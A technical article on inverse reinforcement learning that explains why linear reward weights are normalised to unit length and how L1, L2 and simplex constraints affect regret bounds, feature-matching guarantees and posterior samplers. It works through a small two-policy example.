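# Unit-Norm Constraints on Linear Reward Weights and Posteriors over Reward Directions

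## Linear rewards and why the length of the weights is undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which describes what a person is trying to achieve, from their behaviour. The evidence may be recordings of the person driving, or their answers when asked which of two robot motions they prefer. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Behaviour usually reveals the ratios between the weights much better than their overall size. A unit-norm constraint settles the size by convention, requiring the weight vector to have length one, or at most one, under a chosen measure of length (a "norm").

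Reward weights can be hard to specify by hand, which is a reason to learn them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance against speed, stays well clear of pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently write down the weights.

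### From features to returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the return of a policy, V(π), is the expected discounted sum of those numbers when an agent follows π.

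The features φ(s) are a few numbers that describe a state s. In the driving case, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might equal 1 when the car is in the middle lane. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the weight vector.

A linear reward can still depend on the state in non-linear ways, because the features themselves can be non-linear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2017) pointed out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps the linear form for this reason, because people can read the weights, and because its method of narrowing them down relies on geometry that only makes sense for linear rewards. The features can also be learned. In *Safe Imitation Learning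 via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on recordings of Atari games, froze all but its last layer, and used the 64 outputs of the layer before it as φ(s), so that only the last layer's weights were left to infer.

With a linear reward, the return splits into a part that depends on what the person wants and a part that depends on what the policy does:

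V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)]
  = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]
  = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]
  = w·μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and in every run. The remaining expectation is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call this name "somewhat misleading", since the quantity is an expected, cumulative and discounted total of each feature. The environment's dynamics affect the return only through μ(π), so after computing μ(π) once, we can find the policy's return under any other weight vector with a single dot product.

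### What happens when the weights get longer

A small example will serve throughout. There are two features and two available policies, A and B, with feature expectations

μ(A) = (3, 1) and μ(B) = (2, 3.2).

Policy A collects 3 units of the first feature and 1 of the second, while policy B collects 2 and 3.2. Under the candidate reward w1 = (1, 0), only the first feature matters, so A earns 3 and B earns 2. Under a second candidate, w2 = (0.6, 0.8), A earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and B earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.76, so B does better.

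Now multiply w2 by ten. The returns become 26 and 37.6, and B still wins. In general, for any positive number c,

(cw)·μ(π) = c (w·μ(π)),

so every return grows by the same factor and no two policies change places. A negative c would reverse the ranking, which is why the signs of the weights belong to the direction along with the ratios. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relied on this property when they restricted rewards to a small range for the sake of their sampling algorithm: multiplying the rewards back up afterwards leaves the optimal policy as it was.

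The differences between returns do change. The regret of a policy is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy under test, both under the same reward:

regret(π, w) = max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π).

Many papers call regret the expected value difference, or EVD. Under w2 the regret of A is 3.76 − 2.6 = 1.16, and under 10·w2 it is 11.6, although both rewards give the same ranking of policies. Brown and Niekum pointed out that finding an upper bound on regret is therefore ill-posed unless the scale of the weights is fixed, because multiplying the weights by a suitable positive c can make any non-zero regret arbitrarily small or large.

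Whether the undetermined length of the weights causes problems therefore depends on how the reward is used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same downstream outcome. Length is harmless in this sense when choosing a policy under one known direction. It matters when measuring how much worse one policy is than another, or when adding up returns across several candidate rewards.

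### Four ways to fix or cap the length

The usual constraint sets use different measures of length, and some fix the length while others only cap it. The last column of the table shows which vectors each set allows in the direction of w2, where the weights have the ratio 3 to 4.

| Set | Condition on w | Shape with two features | Vectors in the direction of w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 sphere | squared weights sum to 1 | circle of radius one | (0.6, 0.8) |
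| L2 ball | squared weights sum to at most 1 | filled disc | c·(0.6, 0.8) for every c above 0 and up to 1 |
| L1 sphere | absolute weights sum to 1 | outline of a square standing on its corner | (3/7, 4/7) |
| Simplex | no negative weights, and they sum to 1 | one edge of that square | (3/7, 4/7) |

Brown and colleagues use the L2 sphere in their Atari work, and Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use it in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a robot has to judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations. More recently, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) places both the true weights and the learner's guesses on the sphere.

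*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restricts the weights w to the L2 ball because w and cw produce the same preferences for any positive c. That argument would justify the sphere equally well, since the ball limits the length of w without fixing it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) also uses the ball, with a uniform prior over it.

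Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights lie in the L1 ball, meaning that their absolute values sum to at most one. This keeps every reward between −1 and 1 when the features lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, however, searches the L2 ball. Brown and Niekum use the L1 sphere, which is only the surface of the L1 ball, but call it the "L1-norm unit ball".

The simplex comes from Syed and Schapire and, unlike the other sets, assumes that the designer already knows which features are good and which are bad. Its weights cannot be negative, so more of a feature never lowers the reward. Syed and Schapire wanted this assumption because it lets the learner use that knowledge to do better than the person it learns from. The simplex also makes w a probability distribution, which their game-theoretic method requires. If the signs are unknown, a designer can recover the general case by adding a negated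 copy of each feature and one feature that is always zero, which roughly doubles the number of features.

Choosing between L1 and L2 does not change which policy is best under a given direction, but it does change how regrets under different directions compare. On the L2 sphere, choosing A when w2 is true gives a regret of 1.16, and choosing B when w1 is true gives a regret of 1, so choosing A looks like the worse mistake. On the L1 sphere, w1 is unchanged but w2 shrinks by a factor of 1.4, so the first regret falls to about 0.83 while the second stays at 1. Choosing B now looks like the worse mistake, even though the person's behaviour is the same in both calculations.

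### What a fixed length removes and what it leaves

Fixing the length of the weights removes the free scale and excludes the degenerate solution in which the reward is zero everywhere. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that all policies are optimal under this reward. The zero reward is therefore consistent with anything a person might do. Fixing the length loses no other reward, because any non-zero weight vector can be rescaled to length one, except on the simplex, which also rules out negative weights. The L2 ball keeps the zero vector and every short vector near it.

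Uncertainty about direction remains, and it is usually large. In the running example, A beats B whenever w·(1, −2.2) is positive. If the only evidence is that a perfectly reliable person prefers A, the weights could point in any direction from about −156° to 24°, measured anticlockwise from the first axis, which is half of the unit circle. Ramachandran and Amir give a case in which even a fully known policy does not determine the direction. The demonstrated action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of the three states could reasonably explain the behaviour.

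Some of the remaining rewards differ in direction and still rank all policies identically. The best-known way to produce them is potential shaping, which assigns any number h(s) to each state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −h of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, as stated in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing its expected value; fixing the length of the weights removes only the scaling.

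Whether a linear reward can express the other changes depends on the features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the directions in weight space that behaviour cannot identify: moving along them changes the reward only in ways that leave the optimal behaviour alone. The grid experiment of Abbeel and Ng contains an easy instance. They cut a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions and gave each region its own feature, so that exactly one feature equals 1 in every state. Adding a number b to all 64 weights then raises the reward of every state by b and the return of every policy by b/(1 − γ), which is 100b at their discount factor of 0.99. No comparison between policies is affected. (This depends on runs that never end. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a constant shift is innocuous only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled;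 without that, a positive constant favours policies that make the episode last.)

Scaling weights to unit length after such a shift can change the size of regrets. Suppose there are only two regions, and compare the weights (1, 0) with (2, 1), which add 1 to both. If one policy spends d more units of discounted time in the first region than another does, it must spend d fewer in the second, so its return is higher by d under either reward. Scaling to L2 length one leaves (1, 0) unchanged but divides (2, 1) by √5, which reduces the difference in return to d/√5. Two unit-length vectors can therefore rank all policies the same way but give different values for every nonzero regret. Brown and Niekum acknowledge that, even after normalization to the L1 sphere, infinitely many rewards can make the same policy optimal, with infinitely many values of regret.

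### Inferring a distribution over weights

Since the data rarely single out one direction, Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over weight vectors. They start from a prior P(w), defined on one of the sets above, and update it on the data D:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) P(w).

The result is the posterior. It has no simple formula, so in practice an algorithm draws a long sequence of weight vectors from it. The likelihood P(D | w) models how a person with weights w would behave, and two such models are common.

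For demonstrations, the data are pairs of a state s and the action a that the person took there. Let Q*(s, a; w) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, under the weights w. The softmax likelihood is

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; w)),

where b runs over all the actions available in s. The likelihood of a whole data set is the product over its pairs. Better actions are more probable, and the rationality parameter β controls by how much: at β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always taking the best action. Ramachandran and Amir write this parameter as α, and Brown and Niekum as c.

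For comparisons, the person sees two trajectories (recorded runs) and says which is better. Write Φ(τ) for the sum of the features over the states of trajectory τ, so that its total reward is w·Φ(τ). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, gives

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(τ₁)) / [exp(β w·Φ(τ₁)) + exp(β w·Φ(τ₂))].

Only the difference w·(Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) affects this probability. If the person never errs, each answer cuts the space of weights in half along a flat boundary through the origin. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* treats answers this way.

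Suppose two trajectories have the feature totals of A and B, β = 1, and w1 and w2 are the only candidates and equally likely beforehand. A person with weights w1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and a person with weights w2 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^1.16), about 0.24. If the answer is A, the probability of w1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.75. Both likelihoods contain β multiplied by a quantity that grows with the length of w, so longer weight vectors would change these probabilities but not the ranking of policies.

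The softmax likelihood also takes far more computation than Bradley–Terry, because it requires solving the decision problem again for the optimal action values of every weight vector the sampler proposes. Bradley–Terry needs only dot products with feature totals computed in advance. On Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from 66 comparisons in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a single sample with the softmax likelihood would have taken more than ten hours of training on a GPU. Demonstrations can still be useful alongside comparisons, because each one carries more information. Palan and colleagues therefore use a few demonstrations to form a rough distribution over the L2 ball, with a simpler likelihood based on the total reward of each demonstrated trajectory, and then refine it with comparisons.

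## Worst-case guarantees in feature matching under a bound on the weights

A learner can also do without a probability distribution over weights. If its policy collects nearly the same features as the person's, the policy earns nearly the same return under every weight vector of limited length, so the learner does not need to know which weight vector is true. Abbeel and Ng built their method, feature matching, on this observation. Like an upper bound on regret, the guarantee holds only if the length of the weight vector is limited.

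### From a feature gap to a bound on the loss

Call the person who demonstrates the task the expert, and write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations. The expert need not be optimal. As before, every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the true weights lie in the L1 ball. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ for the Euclidean length. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations are within Euclidean distance ε of μ_E. Then, for every w in the L1 ball,

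|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| = |w·(μ_E − μ(π))|
  ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂
  ≤ ‖w‖₁ ε
  ≤ ε.

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third line holds because a vector's Euclidean length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The argument only needs ‖w‖₂ to be at most one, so the guarantee covers the whole L2 unit ball. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) assumes the L2 bound from the start. This weaker assumption allows rewards larger than one. For example, if 64 features all equal 1 and each has weight 1/8, the weight vector has Euclidean length one but the reward is 8. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the largest error of the linear approximation.

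### The max-margin step

To find such a policy, the algorithm builds a list of policies. It starts with an arbitrary one, computes its feature expectations, and then repeats three steps.

1. Find the w in the L2 ball under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t. That is, maximize t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every listed policy πⱼ, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.
2. Stop if t ≤ ε.
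3. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and add it to the list.

The first step is the support vector machine problem of finding the widest gap between two groups of points, here μ_E alone and the feature expectations of the listed policies. The L2 constraint makes this a quadratic program rather than a linear one. When the optimal t is positive, meaning some w gives the expert a higher value than every listed policy, the best w has length exactly one, because lengthening a shorter vector would increase the margin. The L2 ball and the L2 sphere therefore give the same answer in that case.

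The two policies in the running example have feature expectations μ(A) = (3, 1) and μ(B) = (2, 3.2). If the expert's feature expectations are (2.5, 2.1), halfway between them, and the list starts with A, the gap between the expert and A is (−0.5, 1.1). The best w points along this gap, which gives w = (−0.41, 0.91) and a margin of 1.21. B has a higher value than A under that reward, so the algorithm adds B to the list. The gaps from A and from B to the expert point in opposite directions, so no weight vector gives the expert a higher value than both policies. The margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

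Neither A nor B matches the expert, however. Stopping with t ≤ ε only guarantees that, for each w in the ball, *some* policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer can then pick an acceptable policy by examining at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features. Alternatively, the learner can find the weighted average of the listed feature expectations that is closest to μ_E, and use the weights as probabilities for choosing one policy at the start of each run. In the example, a fair coin toss between A and B gives exactly (2.5, 2.1), so this single mixed policy satisfies the guarantee for every w.

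Mixing A and B is optimal only if the two policies tie for best, which happens under weights of about (0.91, 0.41). These weights are at right angles to (−0.41, 0.91), the vector that the algorithm used, so that vector should not be read as an estimate of what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng accordingly promise only to match the expert's performance, not to recover the reward.

### The worst case under other bounds on the weights

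The weights can be bounded in norms other than L2. If g = μ_E − μ(π) is the feature gap, the learner's loss relative to the expert is w·g. The largest value of w·g over all w with norm at most one is called the *dual norm* of g. If the bound is r instead of one, the worst-case loss is r times as large.

Under an L1 bound, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, while under an L2 bound it weights each feature in proportion to its gap. *Optimization Models and Applications*, by El Ghaoui, shows that if the only restriction is that no weight exceeds one in size, the worst case gives every feature full weight, with the same sign as its gap. Suppose the expert follows B and the learner follows A, so the gaps are g = (−1, 2.2).

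| Bound on w | Worst loss for any g | Worst loss for g = (−1, 2.2) | Weights that attain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights sum to at most 1 (L1) | largest absolute entry | 2.2 | (0, 1) |
| Euclidean length at most 1 (L2) | Euclidean length | 2.42 | (−0.41, 0.91) |
| No weight larger than 1 in size | sum of absolute entries | 3.2 | (−1, 1) |

The policies are the same in every row, and only the set of permitted rewards grows. Each worst loss is a maximum over that set, so it does not depend on how many weight vectors come close to the maximum or how plausible they are. A norm bound used this way determines how strong the guarantee is and does not represent a belief about which rewards are likely.

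The choice of norm also determines what counts as good imitation. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, measure an imitation by its worst loss over a chosen class of costs (a cost is a negative reward). With weights in the L2 ball, this loss is the Euclidean distance between the imitator's and the expert's feature expectations. With non-negative weights in the simplex, it is the largest excess cost on any single feature. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst cost for the current policy and adjusting the policy slightly to reduce that cost, which avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every iteration.

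Brown and Niekum use the bound in the L1 row of the table to evaluate a policy the learner already has. With the weights on the L1 sphere, the worst loss is the largest gap on any single feature, which they call the worst-case feature-count bound. Abbeel and Ng also assume an L1 bound on the weights, but they use the Euclidean length of the vector of gaps, which is never smaller than its largest entry. Using the largest entry instead lowers the bound only slightly in the example, from 2.42 to 2.2. With k features, however, the Euclidean length can be up to √k times the largest entry, or 8 times with 64 features.

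The result bounds the policy's regret, and not just its loss relative to the expert, only if the expert is optimal. Even then the bound can be loose, because the maximum also runs over rewards under which the expert would not be optimal. If we add a third policy C to the example, with feature expectations (0, 3.5), the bound for A is still 2.2, attained at (0, 1). But C does better than B under those weights, so an optimal expert would not have followed B. Among the weights on the L1 sphere that make B optimal, the largest regret of A is about 1.78.

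Brown and Niekum mention further limits of the bound. The expert's feature expectations have to be estimated from demonstrations, and a good estimate may take a great many. The bound cannot use partial demonstrations, and the worst-case reward it relies on may be extremely unlikely given what the expert did. In their driving experiment, the bound ranks a policy that tries to hit other cars above a safe one.

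### How many iterations and demonstrations it takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ) )

iterations. The distance between μ_E and the learner's best mixture is at most √k/(1 − γ) to begin with. As long as it exceeds ε, each new policy multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), which is slightly less than one. In the grid experiment described earlier, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. Taking ε = 5, the formula in the proof allows about 260,000 iterations. Real problems seem to be far easier than this: in a driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations, and that was enough to reproduce all five driving styles they demonstrated.

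They also give a simpler projection version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single mixture and moves it as close to μ_E as possible along the line towards each new policy's feature expectations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognized this as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimize a convex function over a convex set. Here the set consists of the feature expectations of all possible mixtures. It has too many corners to list, but each Frank–Wolfe step only needs the best policy for one linear reward. Known results for the method remove the logarithm from the iteration bound. Zahavy and colleagues also add steps that take probability away from unhelpful policies chosen earlier. The number of iterations then grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the shape of the set.

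So far μ_E was known exactly. If the learner estimates it by averaging m recorded trajectories, then

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same grid, with ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 400,000 trajectories. In the actual experiment a few were enough to bring the learner close to the expert's performance, so this bound too is very pessimistic.

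The factor k at the front comes from the choice of norm. The proof first bounds the estimation error of each feature separately. To keep the Euclidean length of the whole error below ε/2, it then requires each entry to be below ε/(2√k), and the square of that √k produces the factor. If the weights satisfy an L1 bound, the dual-norm rule makes this step unnecessary, since the loss from estimation error is at most the largest single entry. Syed and Schapire, whose simplex is part of the L1 sphere, prove a bound without the factor:

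m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where ε′ = ε/3 if other approximation errors are negligible. For the grid this gives about 57,000 trajectories. They believe that the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm, so they do not count the saving as an advantage of their own method. (With fewer than nine features the older bound is actually the smaller one, because of the 3 in ε′.)

In both sample bounds, halving ε requires four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* obtains error proportional to 1/n from n demonstrations, for linear rewards with an L2 bound and a bonus for randomness in the policy. However, it measures error differently, using the divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories and the squared error in the weights.

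### When the signs of the weights are known

A learner that matches the expert's features can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. In one of the driving styles Abbeel and Ng demonstrated, the goal was to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy.

Restricting the weights to Syed and Schapire's simplex can lower the worst-case loss. Suppose now that the expert follows A and the learner follows B, so g = (1, −2.2). Over the L1 ball, the worst loss is 2.2, attained at (0, −1), a reward that penalizes the second feature. The simplex excludes that reward, so B's worst loss falls to 1, attained at (1, 0). Knowing the signs of the weights does not always help. If the expert follows B and the learner follows A, the worst loss is still 2.2, because the simplex contains (0, 1).

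They then treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, and an adversary chooses weights from the simplex that make ψ look as bad as possible next to the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the adversary chooses first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which does at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative. It is positive when some mixture collects more of every feature than the expert does.

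For instance, suppose a careless expert has feature expectations (2, 1). Policy A collects one more unit of the first feature than this expert, and policy B collects 2.2 more of the second. A mixture that picks A with probability 0.69 and B otherwise collects about 0.69 more of each feature, so it beats the expert by about 0.69 under every weight vector on the simplex. This holds only if the designer has the signs of the weights right. If the true weights are (0, −1), the same mixture does about 0.69 worse than the expert. Adding negated features, as described earlier, protects against such a mistake, but Syed and Schapire point out that it forces v* to zero, and the learner mimics the expert again.

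Their algorithm begins with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the learner is doing relatively badly. After T rounds it returns a mixture that picks each round's policy with probability 1/T. With high probability, its return is at least the expert's return plus v* − ε, provided there are enough demonstrations and

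T ≥ 9 log k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²).

This bound grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows with k log k. However, Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of this kind cannot improve on the 1/ε² dependence, so their variant has the advantage when ε is small.

Syed and Schapire tested the game on a small driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both figures. The game-based learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The signs of the features probably explain most of this success, since the game-based learner got the same results without any demonstrations.

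To learn without an expert, the algorithm sets μ_E to zero and searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the running example, A alone guarantees a return of 1 and B alone guarantees 2. Choosing A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise guarantees 2.375 for any weights on the simplex.

Later work keeps the game but changes the set of rewards or the setting. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to environments where hidden factors may have influenced both the expert's actions and their outcomes. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question, as when a developer fine-tunes a language model on worked examples. They replace the simplex with a finite class of candidate rewards, each of which specifies which answers are correct. The number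 of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and, when the demonstrator always answers correctly, as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The learner must assume that the true reward is in the class but doesn't need probabilities over the candidates.

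## Priors and samplers on the unit sphere, the unit ball and the L1 sphere

A learner that does put probabilities over the candidate rewards needs a prior, and a way to draw weight vectors from the posterior without leaving the chosen set. The usual tool is a Metropolis sampler. It holds a current weight vector w, proposes a nearby vector w̃ at random, and computes the ratio

ρ = P(D | w̃) P(w̃) / [P(D | w) P(w)].

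If ρ is at least one, the sampler moves to w̃. Otherwise it moves with probability ρ, and if it stays, it records w again. In the long run it visits weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. In the running example, suppose w1 and w2 are again the only candidates and the person has preferred A. A move from w1 to w2 has ρ = 0.24/0.73, about 0.33, while the move back is always accepted. The sampler therefore spends about three quarters of its time at w1, which matches the posterior probability of 0.75 calculated earlier.

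This rule is correct only if the proposal is symmetric, meaning that the sampler is as likely to propose w̃ from w as w from w̃. Otherwise, the sampler spends too much time at vectors it proposes often. Whether a proposal is symmetric depends on the shape of the constraint set.

### Gaussian steps on the L2 sphere

Brown and colleagues call their Atari method Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). Its sampler starts from a random unit vector and repeats three steps.

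1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and divide the result by its L2 norm.
2. Compute the Bradley–Terry likelihood of all the comparisons under the new vector, with β = 1, and multiply it by the prior.
3. Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Accept the new vector if the number is below ρ, and otherwise record the old one again.

To see that the proposal is symmetric, take two unit vectors w and v. The sampler proposes v whenever the noisy vector lands anywhere on the ray from the origin through v, at any distance r. The density of v is therefore an integral along that ray:

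q(v | w) ∝ ∫₀^∞ r^(k−1) exp(−‖rv − w‖₂² / (2σ²)) dr,

where k is the number of features and the factor r^(k−1) accounts for the way rays spread apart with distance. Since both vectors have length one,

‖rv − w‖₂² = r² − 2r v·w + 1.

The integral depends on v and w only through their dot product v·w, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Swapping v and w doesn't change the dot product, so q(v | w) = q(w | v).

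The argument fails on the L1 sphere because the L2 norm varies from point to point. The squared distance is r²‖v‖₂² − 2r v·w + ‖w‖₂², which changes when v and w are swapped. Noise of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

The prior in Bayesian REX is flat over the sphere, apart from an extra condition on returns. Whether a density P(w) is flat depends on how area is measured, and here the sampler's proposal determines that measure. The proposal is the same in all directions, so without any data the sampler would cover the sphere evenly.

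Brown and colleagues run the chain for 200,000 steps, discard the first 5,000 as burn-in (when the chain still depends on its starting point), and keep every 20th vector after that, which leaves 9,750. The step size σ is 0.005 for every game except Seaquest, where it is 0.05. With 64 features, each proposal turns w by about 2.3° at the smaller step size and about 22° at the larger.

These steps are small for such a large sphere. If the comparisons carried no information and the sampler accepted every proposal, the average cosine between the current vector and the starting vector would take about 1,270 steps to fall by a factor of e at σ = 0.005. At that rate, the burn-in is long enough to remove the influence of the starting vector, but vectors 20 steps apart would typically differ by only about 10°. The whole run would estimate the mean of w about as precisely as roughly 80 independent draws.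 A real posterior is narrower, so the sampler has a smaller region to explore, though it also rejects some proposals. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their safety bounds depend on the sampler mixing quickly enough to explore the posterior in the steps available.

The sampler can take so many steps because each one takes little computation. The 66 comparisons cover every pair among only 12 demonstrations, so the program can store 12 feature sums and reuse them. Each proposal then needs only 12 dot products of 64 numbers each, or 768 multiplications, however long the games lasted. If the lower layers of the network could also change, every proposal would require passing every frame of every demonstration through the network again.

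### Trading weight between features on the L1 sphere

Brown and Niekum need a different proposal, since their weights must keep absolute values that sum to one. Their sampler changes two weights at a time. For a pair of features i and j, it holds |wᵢ| + |wⱼ| fixed, so the point (wᵢ, wⱼ) can only move along the outline of a square standing on its corner. The sampler picks clockwise or counterclockwise at random and slides the point by a fixed step, which takes absolute weight from one feature and gives it to the other. It does this for every pair of features before it computes the likelihood. (The published pseudocode adds the two weights without taking absolute values, which goes wrong when either is negative.)

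With two features and the published step of 0.01, a clockwise move from (0.43, 0.57) leads to (0.44, 0.56). A move from (0.995, 0.005) reaches the corner at (1, 0) halfway through the step and continues down the next side to (0.995, −0.005), so a weight can change sign, but only by passing through zero.

A single move of this kind is symmetric, because the opposite move undoes it and is equally likely. But a full proposal chains many moves, and if a weight changes sign during the chain, the same sequence of pairs may not lead back to the starting point. The acceptance rule is then only approximately correct. The error is probably small, because each move slides points along an outline without bunching them, so without data the walk leaves a uniform distribution uniform.

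Brown and Niekum run 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th after that, which leaves 495 vectors. That is far fewer than in Bayesian REX, but the softmax likelihood requires solving a decision problem at every step. Small steps make this easier because the optimal policy for the previous weights is usually a good starting point for the next problem.

They also describe how to draw from the L1 sphere directly, without a chain. Draw k independent numbers from the Laplace distribution, which has density exp(−|x|)/2, and divide them by the sum of their absolute values. Each Laplace number comes from a uniform random number z between 0 and 1:

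x = ln(2z) if z < 1/2, and x = −ln(2 − 2z) otherwise.

For example, z = 0.2 and z = 0.9 give −0.92 and 1.61, and dividing by their L1 norm, 2.53, gives w = (−0.36, 0.64). The result is uniform because the joint density of the k numbers is proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁), so all points with the same L1 norm are equally likely. Dividing Gaussian draws by their L2 norm gives a uniform point on the L2 sphere for the same reason.

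Both recipes are special cases of a general formula that Brown and Niekum quote. For the Lp norm, draw each Xᵢ with density proportional to exp(−|x|^p), draw Y from an exponential distribution with mean one, and compute

(X₁, …, X_k) / (Y + Σ|Xᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

This gives a uniform point in the ball. Setting Y to zero puts the point on the surface instead.

### The L2 ball in active preference learning

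In active preference learning, the learner chooses which comparisons to ask about. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed choosing each question so that the answer removes as much volume as possible from the space of candidate weights. Bıyık and Sadigh extended the method to batches of questions, with the weights limited to the L2 ball. They represented the posterior with 1,000 weight vectors drawn by an adaptive Metropolis sampler, which adjusts the shape of its proposals to fit the vectors it has already visited.

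Bıyık and Sadigh speed up sampling by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability with a simpler function. If ψ is the feature totals of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other, the Bradley–Terry probability is 1/(1 + exp(−w·ψ)) and the replacement is min(1, exp(w·ψ)). When the person prefers A in the running example, the replacement is 1 for w1 and 0.31 for w2, instead of 0.73 and 0.24. The sampler uses only the ratio between the values for the two candidates, which hardly changes.

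The ball has a practical advantage over the sphere because it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both versions of the likelihood are log-concave in w, meaning that their logarithms curve downwards or run straight along any line. A uniform prior on the ball therefore gives a posterior without separate peaks between which a sampler could get stuck. On the sphere, the posterior can have separate peaks. For example, if a person answers the same question once each way, the posterior on the unit circle has two peaks on opposite sides, at right angles to ψ. In the disc, the peaks are the ends of a single ridge through the centre. Sadigh and colleagues also use a log-concave distribution over the weights, and they bound the number of iterations their method needs to converge.

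Given the samples, the learner looks for the question whose less informative answer removes the most, by maximizing

min( E[1 − P(first preferred | w)], E[1 − P(second preferred | w)] ),

where the expectations average over the samples. Because the two probabilities sum to one for every w, so do the two expectations, and the minimum can never exceed 1/2. Two identical trajectories reach that maximum, since every w then predicts a coin toss, but the answer to such a question reveals nothing. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, note that later work found the volume-removal objective ill-posed. They also include an alternative that maximizes the information the answer gives about the weights.

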